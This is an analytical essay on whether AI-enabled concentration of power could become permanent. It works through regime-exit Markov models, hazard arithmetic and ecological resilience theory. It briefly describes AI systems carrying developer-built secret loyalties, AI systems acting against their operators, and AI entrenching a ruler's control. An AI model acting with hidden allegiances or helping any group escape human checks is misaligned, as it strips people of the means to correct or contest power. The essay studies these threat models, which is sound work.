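# Could AI-enabled concentration of power become irreversible?

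## The claim that AI could make concentrated power permanent

Progress in artificial intelligence could let one actor or a small group take over decisions that many people and institutions now share. The actor could be a head of state, a government, a military faction or a company. Some researchers who study this risk also claim that power concentrated with the help of AI might never disperse again. Past dictatorships and empires eventually fell, through war, revolt, a palace coup or the death of a ruler, so the claim of permanence needs its own argument.

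### Terms

Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow from the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Power concentration occurs when one actor or a small group gains that ability over the resistance of everyone else. It comes in degrees, and a good deal of it already exists. Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output.

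A political regime is the set of rules that determine who holds power in a state and how they can lose it. Regimes can outlast their leaders. Stalin died in 1953, but the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union until 1991. Autocratisation is a regime's sustained move away from democracy. A country can autocratise for a decade and then move back towards democracy, so autocratisation alone is weak evidence that the change is permanent.

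Lock-in is the term for power becoming permanent or nearly so. The survey *What is lock in* includes Stafforini and Vandermerwe's (2023) definition, under which a property of the world, such as who rules or which values prevail, is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) rejects the everyday sense of lock-in, a trap that nobody is able to leave, as too narrow. A dictator with a perfectly secure grip on power could call an election tomorrow, but if neither the dictator nor any successor ever wants to, society stays as it is. This is one of the central cases that people who worry about lock-in have in mind. Lock-in therefore depends on what the powerful will choose as well as on what everyone else is able to do.

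### A definition in three parts

Stead and Hobbs use the phrase "extreme AI-driven power concentration" only for situations that meet three conditions. AI must enable an actor to acquire power, the actor must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become structurally entrenched in a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

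An actor can gain power by having better access to AI models, controlling the hardware that runs them, or combining AI with existing strengths, such as a large security service. Its lead might grow over years, or it might grow suddenly if one laboratory sets off an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at increasing speed. Control of AI hardware is already concentrated. By Stead and Hobbs' figures, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

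Disempowerment can be political, as when a leader uses surveillance and targeted repression to overwhelm courts and parliaments, or economic, as when automation takes away most people's income from work. It can also be military or epistemic, the latter meaning that one actor controls what other people can find out.

For entrenchment Stead and Hobbs list five mechanisms:

- Rulers could act through loyal AI systems and stop needing the generals, officials and executives who can now mount a challenge.
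- Ordinary people could lose the leverage that comes from being needed as workers, soldiers and administrators.
- A self-reinforcing lead in AI could shield a state or company from its rivals.
- Values built into AI systems could persist where human values would have drifted or died with their holders.
- A society could come to depend on AI systems so heavily that it has no alternative to them.

Only entrenchment bears on irreversibility, because an actor can acquire enormous power, use it to crush a population, and then lose it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population but lost power after four years, when a foreign army defeated them. Similarly, a company might hold a commanding lead in AI only until its competitors caught up.

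Extreme power concentration is irreversible under this definition, so the answer to whether people could reverse it is trivially no. The substantive question is whether any real arrangement would ever meet the entrenchment condition, and evidence about market shares or falling wages does not settle that.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry about permanent power is older than modern AI. George Orwell's novel *1984* describes four ways ruling groups fall: outsiders conquer them, they govern so badly that the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group arises, or they lose the confidence and will to govern. In Orwell's account, a ruling class that could guard against all four would stay in power permanently.

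The economist Bryan Caplan treated this as a serious hypothesis in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argued that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century were more stable than their short lives suggest. The Nazis lost power only because they were conquered. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved under them, and change came later, from new leaders who were unwilling to keep accepting such suffering. Regimes were most vulnerable at succession, and contact with the outside world made them more so, since senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out that influence by closing its borders, but it would then stagnate and its rivals would overtake it. It would not face this dilemma if there were no free countries left, which is why Caplan regarded world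 government as the most dangerous political development.

Caplan thought better surveillance would do little to help totalitarian regimes last, because the main threat to them came from secret sceptics inside the party, and ordinary police methods already kept everyone else in fear. He worried much more about technologies that could expose those sceptics or keep a leader alive indefinitely. He discussed AI mainly in a footnote, responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one nation subjugate the rest. Caplan argued that no nation could keep a monopoly on the breakthrough long enough to do this, a claim people still dispute.

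Bostrom contributed the concept of a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could be good or bad. Today, other states can invade a badly run country or outcompete it, its people can emigrate, foreign inventions filter in, and flourishing neighbours serve as a model for reformers. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, because there would be no independent states outside it. Bostrom adds that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

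The philosopher Toby Ord then classed the outcome as an existential catastrophe, a disaster from which humanity could never recover. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) distinguishes these catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. According to an EA Forum entry, Ord further divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. A totalitarian dystopia falls under "some", because a few people want it and force it on the rest. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord called it "a world in chains".

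AI became central to the discussion later. 80,000 Hours named external competition, internal resistance and the succession problem as three forces that had brought down totalitarian regimes, and described how advanced AI might counter each one. Since 2025 the discussion has focused less on totalitarian states and surveillance, and more on the replacement of human labour and on any small group with privileged access to AI, including a company's leadership. Hadshar's profile gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. Whoever runs a project of that size has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable, but a group with a large AI workforce would not. If machines also did the economic and military work, Hadshar argues, strikes and uprisings would be ineffective. AI systems could preserve a dead dictator's values, and a single global hegemon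 would face no external threat.

### What AI can do in late 2026

How close this is depends on whether AI can do the work of the people rulers now need. AI agents, models that plan and carry out many steps using software tools, now often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and companies run them individually or in large teams. Officials and analysts spend much of their day on comparable work with files, reports and draft decisions, so agents could plausibly take over a good part of it. Guards are harder to replace because their work is physical and requires robots or autonomous weapons as well as software. Hadshar cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Methods for making AI systems reliably pursue their operators' goals are also still imperfect,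 so a would-be usurper may hesitate to rely on systems that could act against them.

### The argument

Taken together, these writings suggest an argument in five steps.

1. Concentrated power has ended through a limited set of exit routes, such as coups, uprisings, elections, foreign defeat and the deaths of rulers.
2. AI could close each of these routes.
3. AI could close all of them together.
4. Nothing new would later reopen them.
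5. So AI-enabled concentration of power could become permanent.

The argument assumes that somebody already holds concentrated power, which may never happen. Hadshar allows that it is possible that AI capabilities will level off, that no developer will gain a lasting lead, or that regulators, voters and the people who are powerful today will successfully defend their positions.

Premise 1 needs a count of how a large number of regimes actually ended, and some reason to believe that the resulting list of ways they end is close to complete. Existing lists differ. Orwell includes a ruling class's loss of nerve, 80,000 Hours has succession in roughly that place, and neither mentions elections, since both were considering totalitarian states. An omission matters a great deal, because a ruler who blocked every listed route could still lose power through an unlisted one. There are also few totalitarian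 cases, and Caplan remarks that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it basically counts as one observation.

Premise 2 needs separate evidence for each route, and that evidence has to cover the technology's net effect. Photocopiers and fax machines were tools of administration, but critics of Orwell whom Caplan discusses credit them with helping people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise. AI might do something similar by helping citizens coordinate or by exposing what officials do. Evidence that a government can use AI to identify protesters therefore has to be weighed against evidence of what the protesters can do with AI. Hadshar's point about strikes assumes that machines do all the economic and military work, so we can learn only a little about it from today's partly automated states.

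Even good evidence on each route separately would not establish premise 3, because closing one route can open another. In Caplan's dilemma, for example, sealing the border protects the succession but exposes the regime to stronger rivals. AI may create similar dilemmas. A ruler who replaces disloyal guards with machines no longer has to fear the guards, but has to fear whoever trained the machines or can break into them. Hadshar lists hacking and secret loyalties (hidden allegiances that a developer builds into an AI system) among the ways a small group could seize a government, and a dictator's government is as vulnerable to them as a democratic one. Establishing premise 3 therefore requires describing a single arrangement that would keep all the routes closed at once, and the usual candidate is a world without rival states.

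Premise 4 is the hardest to support because it is a negative claim about an open-ended future, which history cannot directly confirm. The best available reasons are theoretical, and Forethought offers some. Societies have kept changing partly because rulers die, cannot fix the values of the next generation, and face new inventions and foreign competitors. Each of these sources of change could end. Inventions, for example, could stop once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything there is to discover. A society could therefore change unpredictably for a while and then settle into a lasting state. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the technical case that AI could keep an institution stable indefinitely. But Caplan argues that the Soviet system ended because of what its own leaders came to want, so a defender of premise 4 must also show that the people or machines in charge would never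 change their minds.

The premises also need different kinds of support, and strong support for one does not make up for weak support for another. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, for AI catastrophes in general, evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway. For example, a society may delegate a great many decisions to AI systems and still keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They define the loss of human influence as permanent only when the realistic means of restoring it are also gone.

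"Permanent" in the conclusion can mean that the chance of escape is zero in every future year, or that it is so small that nobody should expect an escape for many centuries. Someone who accepts all four premises in a weak form, where existing ways to escape are nearly closed and new ones are unlikely to appear, has reason to believe the second but not yet the first.

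## What an absorbing state is, and how it differs from a very long-lived one

Whether the chance of escaping a regime is zero or tiny matters little over a single lifetime, but over many centuries it determines whether a society recovers at all. The standard tool for analyzing this difference is the Markov chain, a simple model of random change.

A Markov chain describes a system that moves among a fixed set of states in time steps. At each step the system either stays where it is or moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on its present state, not on how it got there or how long it has been there. The simplest version for political regimes has two states, democracy and autocracy, and a time step of one year. The yearly probabilities form a table, called the transition matrix, with a row for each state a country could be in now and a column for each state it could be in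 next year. Each row adds up to 100%, so if the probability of staying in a state is 100%, the probability of leaving it is zero. Such a state is called absorbing.

### A world with two kinds of regime

Suppose that 1% of democracies fall each year and 2% of autocracies democratise.

| | Democracy next year | Autocracy next year |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy now | 99% | 1% |
| Autocracy now | 2% | 98% |

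Suppose that each year, on average, 1% of democracies become autocracies and 2% of autocracies become democracies. In a world of 100 democracies and 50 autocracies, an average of one country then switches in each direction every year, so the share of autocracies holds steady at a third. The world drifts towards this mix wherever it starts. In general, if democracies become autocracies at rate *a* and autocracies become democracies at rate *b*, the long-run share of autocracies is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

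If only 0.2% of autocracies democratise each year, the long-run share of countries that are autocracies rises to 83%. If autocracies never democratise, autocracy is an absorbing state and every country eventually ends up in it, however rarely democracies fall.

These last two worlds would look much the same for a long time. If both began with only democracies, after a century 58% of countries would be autocracies in the world where escape is rare, and 63% in the world where it is impossible. After five centuries, the figures would be 83% and 99%.

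In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) applied the same formula to data on 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. On average, 2.06% of dictatorships became democracies each year and 2.42% of democracies became dictatorships, which implies slightly more dictatorships than democracies in the long run. In countries with incomes above $5,000 a head (in 1985 dollars), the rates were 5.71% and 0.23%, which implies a long-run share of dictatorships of about 4%. Differences of a few percentage points in the annual rates can therefore greatly change the long-run share of dictatorships.

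### Exit hazard and length of life

A regime's exit hazard is the probability that it ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. If the hazard is the same every year, the average life of a regime in years is one divided by the hazard, and the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − hazard) to the power *t*.

| Yearly exit hazard | Average life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
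|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | practically nil |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0 | unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Small annual risks add up over decades. Przeworski and Limongi give the example of Taiwan, which grew rich under a dictatorship and then democratised. If the dictatorship had faced a 2% risk each year of ending for reasons unrelated to wealth, it would have had about an even chance of ending between 1961 and 1995 anyway. But as the bottom two rows of the table show, nine out of ten regimes with an annual hazard of 0.1% survive their first century, so a century of survival hardly distinguishes them from regimes that will last forever.

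A regime's total hazard combines the risks from all the exit routes open to it. With five independent routes, each carrying a 1% yearly risk, the total is 4.9% and the average life is about 20 years. If a ruler closed four of them, the average life would rise to a century. To reach a thousand years, the ruler would also have to cut the remaining risk by nine-tenths. The argument for permanence therefore depends on AI closing the routes together. Democracies have a similar problem. According to *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), new democracies become safer from military coups as they age, but not from elected leaders who take over the state from within.

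### When the hazard keeps falling

A regime that faces the same yearly hazard, or chance of ending, will eventually end, however small that hazard is, unless it is zero. But a ruler who keeps improving surveillance or replacing unreliable officials may face a smaller hazard each year. Such a regime is still certain to end if the sum of all its future yearly hazards is infinite, but it has a positive chance of lasting forever if the sum is finite and no single year is certain to be fatal. This is because, for small hazards, the chance of survival is roughly *e* to the power of minus the sum, which shrinks to zero only if the sum grows without limit.

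Suppose the hazard is 5% a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that. The hazards add up to 1, and the regime has about a 36% chance of lasting forever. Now suppose the hazard is 5% divided by the number of the decade, which gives 5%, 2.5%, 1.67%, 1.25% and so on. This regime also gets safer every decade, but its hazards add up without limit, so it is certain to fall eventually. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 7%. The two regimes have identical hazards for the first twenty years, so nobody watching them during that time could tell them apart.

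So a regime can have a real chance of being permanent even if its hazard is never exactly zero. But it isn't enough for AI to make the regime safer every year. The hazard has to keep falling fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. If some source of risk, such as an unforeseen invention, never drops below one in a thousand a year, that sum is infinite and the regime will end at some point. The fourth premise of the argument for permanence, that nothing new would reopen the exits, therefore depends more on the sum of such leftover risks than on their size in any one year.

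### An estimate from two centuries of regimes

*Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) fitted a Markov chain to yearly political scores for 195 countries between 1800 and 2018. The scores run from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Each of the 21 scores was a state, so the transition matrix had 441 entries, and many of those moves appear rarely or never in the data. Klimm therefore used a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a starting assumption. In this case, Klimm added 1/21 of an imaginary observation to the count for every possible move.

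A full autocracy had a 97.5% probability of keeping its score for another year, compared with about 78% for a regime in the middle of the scale. Small changes were more likely than large ones. For example, a country at −9 had a 1.9% chance of moving up one point and a 0.2% chance of jumping to +10. Klimm then simulated 100,000 regimes that began as full autocracies. Half reached a score above zero within 69 years, the average was 84 years, and fewer than 1% took longer than 287 years. Full democracies took a median of 244 years to fall below zero. In the model, the share of autocracies peaks at 34% in 2063. In the long run, 46% of countries are full democracies and 28% are autocracies, with the rest in between. (The article's conclusion gives 49% and 26%.)

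On these numbers, full autocracy tends to persist but is nowhere near absorbing. How well they apply to an autocracy with advanced AI depends mainly on whether transition rates stay fixed. Klimm checked this by re-estimating the matrix from data starting in 1800, 1850, 1900 and 1950 and got similar results, though these samples overlap heavily. Full democracy was also the most common outcome in separate estimates for the years before the Second World War, during the Cold War and since, though the earliest period had more autocracies. This is decent evidence that industrialisation and two world wars did not change the rates drastically. But data ending in 2018 cannot test the claim that AI will change them.

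Klimm also assumes that history has no influence beyond the present score. A statistical comparison favoured this model over ones that include more of the past. However, including even one more year means estimating 8,820 probabilities instead of 420, from only about 17,000 country-years, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect of history. *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) found that some regimes stay the same for far longer than a constant yearly chance of change would predict.

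Another simplification is to use one matrix for every country. *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (2024) reports that electoral autocracies, which hold elections but are not democratic, move in a different pattern from consolidated democracies. Klimm's own estimates also vary widely by country, with mostly autocratic futures for Oman and China and mostly democratic ones for Switzerland and New Zealand. Averaging over such differences can hide very durable regimes. If half of all autocracies had an annual hazard of 5% and half had one of 0.1%, 46% would last a century, almost all of them from the durable half. Applying the average hazard of 2.55% to every autocracy would put that share at only 8%.

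Klimm also treats countries as independent of one another, while acknowledging that regimes sometimes fall in waves, as in Europe in the 1930s and at the end of the Cold War. This assumption matters if an autocracy can democratise only while a free country exists somewhere to support or inspire its reformers. In that case, any single autocracy could still democratise, but a world consisting entirely of autocracies would be absorbing.

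### Why no record can prove a hazard of zero

Because of the imaginary observations, even a move that no country has ever made has a small positive probability in Klimm's matrix, so no state could have come out as absorbing, whatever the data. A plain count of past moves can produce a zero, but that would be weak evidence that the move is impossible.

Medical statisticians face this problem too, because a drug may harm nobody in a small trial and still be dangerous. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the largest risk compatible with a clean record. For regimes, if the chance of exit in a given year is *h*, the chance of seeing no exits in *n* regime-years (one regime in power for one year counts as one) is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *h* gives the upper bound, since at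 any higher *h* a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. When *n* is more than about 30, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, calls the rule of three.

Przeworski and Limongi found that 32 democracies had spent a total of 736 years with incomes above $6,055 a head, and none had collapsed. Above that income, they wrote, democracies "could expect to last forever". But by the rule of three, the record is also compatible with a risk of collapse of up to 0.41% a year. At 0.41%, a rich democracy would last about 245 years on average, and about a third of them would fall within a century. This bound is optimistic because it treats the 736 years as independent trials, although the 32 democracies lived through the same few decades and often had the same allies.

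Later events have cast doubt on the claim. Good Authority's *Why Turkey's authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* points out that Turkey's coups of 1960, 1971 and 1980 fitted the pattern, since incomes then were between about $3,200 and $5,300. The country was richer when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan pulled it towards autocracy. The article did not yet count him as a full-blown despot, so Turkey was then a warning rather than a clear counterexample.

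The same arithmetic applies to a claim that some future autocracy is permanent. Showing that its hazard is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 regime-years without an exit. Dozens of similar regimes might accumulate that record within a century. A single world government would need 3,000 years, and even then nobody could rule out an average life of a thousand years. Anyone who claims that a state is absorbing therefore has to show, from how it works, that every way out is blocked and will stay blocked.

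### Three hard cases

A Markov chain requires a list of states, and whether a regime has ended can depend on that list. Przeworski and Limongi count successive dictatorships as one continuous spell, "even if ayatollahs succeed a shah". By their count nothing ended in Iran in 1979, although the revolution replaced the rules that decided who held power and so ended one political regime and began another. Their method suits the question of whether Iranians will ever live in a democracy, but not the question of whether a particular dynasty can keep power. In mathematics, a *closed class* is a group of states that a system can move among but never leave. A country in which every dictatorship gave way to another dictatorship would be in a closed class. Its rulers, and even its official ideology, could change many times without its people getting any power back.

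The exit hazard includes every cause of change, including a ruler's own decision to reform. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that the people in charge will decide to hold free elections, the hazard is at least 0.5%, however helpless everyone else is. If that chance is zero for every future ruler, as with Forethought's secure dictator, and nobody else can force a change, the state is absorbing. A ruler might also reform only partly, freeing some prisoners and allowing local elections while keeping firm control of the army and the courts. The country's score on Klimm's scale would rise, perhaps by several points, but if the regime always stopped short of reforms that could cost it power, it would only be moving within a closed class.

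The most troubling case is one in which recovery is possible, but only after a catastrophe. *When Democracy Breaks*, a volume of historical case studies, contrasts Czechoslovakia, Chile and Argentina, where democracy returned largely through forces inside the country, with Germany and Japan, where it returned only after an outside power defeated them in war and installed a new structure. Neither wartime regime was absorbing or long-lived, but their hazard rates do not measure the tens of millions of deaths in the war that removed them.

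A catastrophe could also destroy a society instead of freeing it, and extinction is an absorbing state. Suppose an autocracy has a 0.1% chance each year of giving way to something better and a 0.3% chance of ending in a disaster that kills everyone. It would last 250 years on average, which is short compared with many empires, but people would have only a one in four chance of ever recovering from it. How long a regime lasts is therefore a separate question from whether people can recover from it, and they may never recover even from a regime that is not especially durable.

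### A scale of irreversibility

Regimes at the lower end of the scale can be reversed, though doing so may cause appalling harm. They have exit hazards of around 1% a year or more, so they tend to end within decades or about a century. The average full autocracy in Klimm's model belongs in this group, as does Nazi Germany.

A near-absorbing regime has a hazard so low that it lasts for centuries or longer. The cutoff is a convention, but an annual hazard of 0.5%, which gives an average life of 200 years, is reasonable. Most people born under such a regime would die under it, and so would their children. Near-absorbing regimes need not be oppressive. By Klimm's estimate, full democracies last 337 years on average before first becoming autocracies, so they also qualify.

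An absorbing state has a hazard of exactly zero, so it never ends. A regime whose hazard shrinks fast enough comes close to this, since it has a real chance of never ending. Stead and Hobbs require an order that nobody can "meaningfully" contest or reverse, which seems to include near-absorbing regimes. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of escape takes almost 700 years to reach one half, so the regime would probably outlast everyone alive at its start.

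Evidence can help assess whether AI could create a near-absorbing regime in a way that it cannot for an absorbing one. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, dictatorships gave way to democracy at a rate of about 2% a year. To turn a typical dictatorship into a near-absorbing regime with an average life of 500 years, AI would have to cut that rate tenfold, to 0.2% a year across all exit routes combined.

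## Tipping points and hysteresis: what resilience theory says about recovery

Resilience theory addresses what holds a regime in place and how much it would take to restore what it replaced, whereas exit hazards describe only how often regimes end. The theory began in ecology, where researchers wanted to know why some lakes, forests and fish stocks recover from damage while others settle into a new condition that persists after the damage stops.

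### Stability and resilience

Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) distinguished two properties that ecologists had tended to confuse. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and the faster and more smoothly it returns, the more stable it is. Resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb while keeping the same relationships among its parts.

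A system can have a lot of resilience and little stability, or the reverse. The spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on fir trees in eastern Canada, is normally very rare, but its numbers have exploded six times since the early 1700s. Each outbreak destroys much of the mature fir but leaves spruce and birch, which fir would otherwise crowd out. Young fir then grows back among them. The forest is very unstable in Holling's sense but also very resilient, since the same mix of species has returned after every outbreak.

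If the distinction carries over to politics, how quickly a government restores order after a protest is a poor guide to how large an uprising it could survive. A democracy with constant demonstrations and frequent changes of government might be more resilient than a dictatorship that has been quiet for decades.

A common way to picture resilience is a ball in a landscape of valleys. After a small push the ball rolls back to the bottom of its valley, but a push over the ridge sends it into the next one. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of positions from which the system returns to it. A system with more than one such equilibrium under the same outside conditions has alternative stable states, and ecologists call a large, lasting move between them a regime shift, a term unrelated to political regimes.

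Holling inferred the existence of such basins partly from the history of fishing in the Great Lakes. Before 1930, fishers took large catches of lake sturgeon, of herring in Lake Erie and of whitefish in Lake Huron. Each catch stayed high for a long time and then crashed, and the fish did not return to their earlier numbers when fishing eased. Sturgeon grow and mature slowly, so their failure to recover was unsurprising, but slow growth and maturation do not explain why herring and whitefish also failed to recover.

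### A model of tipping and return

A single equation reproduces this behaviour:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here *x* is the state of the system, dx/dt is the speed at which it changes, and *r* stands for outside conditions. In a political reading, a negative *x* means that power is dispersed and a positive *x* means that it is concentrated. Then *r* is the net advantage that conditions give to whoever is trying to concentrate power, for example through cheap surveillance. The term *x* represents self-reinforcement, because people with power can use it to gain more, and people who share power can use it to keep it shared. The term −*x*³ is negligible when *x* is near zero and strong when *x* is far from zero, so it stops either process from continuing without limit. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *x* or *r* for a real country.

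The system is at rest where dx/dt is zero, which is at *x* = −1, 0 and 1 when *r* = 0. The outer two points are stable, but the middle one is the ridge between the valleys, and the slightest push sends the system away from it. All three points move as *r* changes.

| *r* | Dispersed state | Ridge | Concentrated state | Push that concentrates power | Push that disperses it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
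| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 | 0.45 | 1.46 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 | 0.11 | 1.68 |
| 0.4 | none | none | 1.16 | none needed | no push is enough |

Suppose power is dispersed and *r* rises slowly from zero. For a long time *x* drifts only from −1 to −0.63. Meanwhile, resilience, the largest push that the dispersed state can withstand, falls by almost nine-tenths. By the end of this drift, the system also recovers from small disturbances about ten times more slowly, an effect called critical slowing down. The dispersed state and the ridge meet where 1 − 3*x*² = 0, which gives *x* ≈ −0.577 and *r* ≈ 0.385. Beyond that point the dispersed state no longer exists, and *x* moves to about 1.15.

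Reversing the last small increase in *r* now achieves almost nothing. Even at *r* = 0, where power was securely dispersed before, *x* stays at 1. The concentrated state disappears only when *r* falls to about −0.385. This gap between the point of collapse and the point of return is called hysteresis. Because of it, people would have to lower *r* by 0.77 to undo a shift that happened at 0.385, twice as far as it had risen.

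They could also leave *r* alone and push *x* directly, as a revolution might. The push needed is 1.00 at *r* = 0, 1.46 at *r* = 0.3, and only 0.45 at *r* = −0.3. Improving conditions therefore helps even when it does not restore the old state by itself, because a smaller revolt can then succeed.

Recovery is still possible if someone can bring *r* back down. If nobody can, it depends on where *r* is stuck. Between −0.385 and 0.385, a large enough push can still disperse power. Above 0.385, the concentrated state is the only equilibrium, so power would concentrate again even if a revolution dispersed it completely.

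Real systems also receive continual shocks, which may eventually add up to enough of a push to escape. A standard approximation from physics, due to Kramers, gives the average wait for an escape if the shocks are random and normally distributed. At *r* = 0, the wait is about 1,150 units of time with a noise strength of 0.3, and about 1.2 million with a noise strength of 0.2. So a ruler who made shocks a third weaker would extend the average wait about a thousandfold and could turn an ordinary regime into a near-absorbing one. The state would be truly absorbing only if shocks were limited in size so that they could never carry the system over the ridge. The thousandfold figure also depends on very large shocks being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. If world wars and financial collapses are more common than that, escape comes much sooner.

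### Lakes, grasslands and fish

Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands, turned murky and later recovered, and researchers monitored it for three decades. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues describe the changes in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*. The lake was originally clear, with underwater meadows of stoneworts, a plant-like alga. Sewage and farm runoff added phosphorus. In the late 1960s, with phosphorus above 0.20 milligrams per litre, the stoneworts died off and the water turned murky.

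In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus entering the lake by about two-thirds and began flushing the lake with cleaner water. Floating algae soon fell to about a quarter of their peak, but the water did not become clearer. Wind and bream, a fish that feeds on the lake bottom, kept stirring up sediment, and there were no plants to hold it down. Stoneworts later returned to the shallowest parts, and for several years clear and murky water existed side by side. From 1993 onwards, commercial fishers removed much of the bream. The stoneworts spread, zebra mussels came back and filtered the water, and by 1996 the whole lake was clear. By then phosphorus was below 0.10 milligrams per litre, half the level at which the lake had lost its plants.

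In the model's terms, the managers lowered *r* in 1979, but full recovery took 17 years and came only after fish had also been removed, which pushed *x*. Ibelings and colleagues acknowledge that field data alone cannot prove which change caused which.

Sometimes improving conditions has no effect unless someone also changes the system directly. Holling describes dry cattle ranges in the western United States where grazing and fire prevention let shrubs and trees replace grass. A 17-year experiment found that once the trees were using most of the soil's moisture, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back; people had to remove the trees.

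Newfoundland's cod are the best-known case of slow recovery. After decades of heavy fishing, Canada closed the northern cod fishery in 1992, initially for two years. It lifted the moratorium only in 2024, when the stock was still far below its size in the early 1960s. The slow recovery is weak evidence of hysteresis because outside conditions never returned to what they had been. People kept catching some cod during the closure, and capelin, the cod's main prey, had also collapsed.

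Holling also noticed that most of the ecosystems that recovered fully were open, so species could recolonise them from elsewhere. In one laboratory experiment, predatory mites and the mites they ate could not coexist for long in an undivided enclosure. When experimenters added barriers that slowed movement, both species persisted, because mites from one patch could resettle another after a local extinction. Neighbouring democracies may help a country recover in a similar way, but a singleton would have no such neighbours.

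### How common alternative stable states are

Lake Veluwe might be unusual. A sudden change alone does not show that a system has two stable states, since a system with only one can also respond sharply to a small change in conditions. A system with one stable state would recover as soon as conditions improved. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) concluded that field observations can provide hints of alternative stable states, and ecologists have turned to experiments for firmer evidence.

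Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, found 35 experiments that could in principle show whether a system has more than one stable state. An experimenter can test this by raising and lowering a condition to see whether the system switches at different points, disturbing the system to see whether it fails to recover, or starting identical systems from different positions to see whether they stay apart. Schröder and colleagues counted a state as stable only if it outlasted every individual organism present at the start. Fourteen of the experiments were inconclusive, mostly because they were too short. Of the other 21, 13 found alternative stable states and 8 did not. Alternative stable states appeared in 10 of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments, but in only 3 of the 9 conclusive field experiments.

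Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, found no sign of alternative stable states in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States, although shallow lakes were supposed to be the textbook example. They compared nutrient levels with chlorophyll, a measure of the amount of algae. If the lakes had two stable states, averaging several years of data should have sorted them into two groups. Instead, averaging brought them closer to a single line. In the 99 lakes with five years of data, nutrients explained 71% of the variation in chlorophyll in single years and 84% in the five-year averages.

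This finding conflicts less with Lake Veluwe than it seems to, because the algae there also declined promptly when phosphorus fell. The hysteresis was mainly in the sediment, the fish and the plants, which chlorophyll measurements do not cover. Even so, the finding considerably weakens the case for treating hysteresis as normal.

Wider reviews reach similar conclusions. Davidson and colleagues cite one in which very few of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh water met strict criteria. They also cite a large meta-analysis in which thresholds were rarely detectable and most responses to environmental change were gradual. But pooling data from many ecosystems can hide real thresholds, because each ecosystem may tip at a different point. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* attributes much of the dispute to researchers working at different scales, on different systems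 and with different methods. The safest reading is that alternative stable states exist, but that assuming them in a particular system requires evidence about that system.

That evidence is hard to get for political regimes. Nobody can run controlled experiments on states, and under Schröder and colleagues' standard a regime would have to outlast everyone alive when it began. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, which would not have been long enough.

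### The rigidity trap

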